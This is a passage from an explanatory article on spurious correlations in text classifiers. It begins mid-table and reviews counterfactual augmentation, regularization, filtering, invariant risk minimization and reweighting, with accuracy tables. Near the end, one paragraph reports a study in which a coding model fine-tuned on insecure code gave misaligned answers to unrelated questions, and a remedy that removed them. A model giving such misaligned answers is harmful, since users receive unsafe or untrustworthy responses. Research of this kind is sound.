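| Original reviews | 81.6 | 61.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
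| Plus automatic counterparts | 74.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
| Plus counterparts using words that people chose | 77.3 | 85.7 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| Plus counterparts that people wrote | 81.8 | 86.9 | not tested | not tested |

The paper's main reported gain of 12 to 25 points requires people to list the words that matter. The fully automatic version gained 13 points on film reviews and 11 on Kindle reviews, but lost accuracy on ordinary test reviews. Wang and Culotta attribute this loss to the classifier relying less on spurious correlations, which still hold in those reviews. But counterparts written by people caused no such loss on films, so clumsy automatic edits probably contributed.

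The method has no obvious equivalent for labels about a text's source, such as whether its writer has depression. Replacing "sad" with "happy" in a depressed person's post does not produce a post by somebody without depression. For natural language inference, language models can now write the counterfactual examples. *UNMASK* reports that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) takes this approach, but tests it on ELECTRA-Small, a small classifier.

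### Keeping words near their pretrained positions

Chew and colleagues studied how training changes a model's word vectors. They selected Amazon reviews so that "book" occurred only in positive ones and "movie" only in negative ones. Before training, the words with vectors closest to that of "movie" included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included the negative words "flawed" and "disappointing".

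Their remedy is regularization, which here means a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. One version penalizes changes in the words' vectors. Another penalizes changes in the parameters θ from their pretrained values θ₀:

loss = classification error + λ Σ (θ − θ₀)²

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. Two other versions freeze the pretrained model. One trains only a final classifier, and the other also trains extra vectors, called a prompt. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on test texts with the planted pattern, and on texts that contain the planted words without the pattern. In the online comments, the planted cue was the word "people", which occurred only in toxic comments.

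| Training method | Amazon, with pattern (%) | Amazon, without (%) | Comments, with pattern (%) | Comments, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen model | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Penalty on vectors | 92.9 | 85.7 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Penalty on parameters | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Frozen model with trainable prompt | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
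| Ordinary, on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The penalty on parameters recovered most of the lost accuracy with little downside. It also treats all words alike, so misjudging whether "not" is a genuine signal can't affect it. However, the planted words were content words that predicted the label perfectly. A model might need only a small change in its parameters to use a comma that shifts the odds slightly, and the penalty would do little to prevent that change.

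### Filtering out suspect examples

A developer can also discard every training text that matches an artefact pattern, as Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did with posts about religion. Filtering raised accuracy on their separate test dataset by 5 points, but the standard deviation over five training runs was 3 points without filtering and 6 with it. The gain therefore has a standard error of about 3 points and may be partly due to chance.

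Filtering also works only for rare patterns. Few posts contain ">" closely followed by "#", but discarding every post with a comma or an "I" would leave hardly anything to train on.

### Can there be too much balancing?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing every word would also remove useful knowledge. When a text doesn't give the full context, people rely on default assumptions, such as that somebody who receives a gift is happy. This assumption is sometimes wrong, but a model could not learn it from data in which gifts please people exactly half the time. Similarly, a reader who sees only "not for me" will reasonably assume a complaint, but a model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn to do so.

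Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which some dataset builders discard any example that is easy for an existing model, and stronger models then pick up subtler correlations in what is left. On SWAG, a common-sense test built this way, accuracy rose from 59% for the first models to 86% for a later one. They would rather have models detect missing context and then either ask the user for it or decline to answer.

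Their argument is a good reason not to balance everything, but it doesn't justify keeping "!!" as a cue, because "!!" has no bearing on whether one sentence follows from another. They accept that balancing can remove some artefacts and improve performance on new data.

### Newer tests

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested invariant risk minimization, a training method that favours cues with the same relation to the label in every data source. Suppose a planted word matches the label 70% of the time in one source and 90% in another. The best weight for it, measured in log odds, is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 in the first source and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single weight suits both. A cue that matches 80% of the time in both has a best weight of 1.39 in each. The method minimizes

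Σ over sources [ error + λ × (slope of the error in *w* at *w* = 1)² ]

where *w* multiplies all the classifier's scores. The slope is zero when rescaling the scores would not reduce the error, so the penalty discourages a classifier whose scores are too confident for one source and too cautious for another.

Grunenwald and colleagues planted cues in three datasets, in some cases by inserting tokens before function words such as "the" and "of". When they reversed the cue in the test data, their method scored 6.9 to 58.1 points higher than ordinary training. On test data that resembled the training data, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower. These conditions favoured the method because the researchers had made the cue's strength differ between sources. If the sources are identical, the method has no difference to detect and works like ordinary training. They also note that earlier researchers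 found little benefit when using MultiNLI's natural genres as the sources.

Two remedies in *UNMASK* each involve a trade-off. The paper's cues for toxic comments include the frequency of second-person pronouns, which may be partly genuine, like "you" in the hate speech tweets. Retraining BERT's final layer on data balanced for the cues raised accuracy on the worst-served group, defined by label and the identity mentioned, from 59.0% to 71.8%, but lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. The other remedy gives less weight to examples that a simple model can classify from the cues alone. When the simple model used *UNMASK*'s cues instead of a list of single words, this remedy produced fewer false alarms on harmless comments about all eight identities, but missed more toxic comments about each of them.

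Both studies use models from 2018 and 2019, so they don't show how well these remedies work on current language models. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test on a 32-billion-parameter coding model. Training the model on insecure code made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The remedy keeps the model from relying more on an unwanted factor during training, without deleting the factor. It removed all the misaligned answers and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task. This is encouraging, but the test concerned generated answers, not a classifier's use of commas, and Fomin's remedies for prompt filters failed.

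Joshi and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by giving a large language model instructions and a few examples instead of training it on a biased collection. The model then can't learn that collection's comma rates from thousands of texts. It may still pick up patterns from the examples, as GPT-3 did in the study by Elazar and colleagues.

### Repairing the collection or the model

Repairing a dataset requires knowing where the artefact came from. Deleting the extra spaces in HC3 takes a few lines of code. The travel company would have to pay the same people to write both the honest and the fake reviews, which costs more. But every classifier it later trains on those reviews will benefit, and it can set some of the reviews aside as a test set on which commas don't help.

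Repairing a model can be cheaper, but the developer has to repeat the work for each new model. Some methods also need a list of cues, and invariant risk minimization needs several data sources in which the cue's strength differs. Most importantly, the old test set still contains the artefact, so a successful repair can lower the score. Grunenwald and colleagues' method lost accuracy on familiar data in all nine of their main experiments, and a developer choosing by that score would have returned to the classifier that used the planted cue. Even a team that can only afford to repair the model therefore needs some new texts to test it on.
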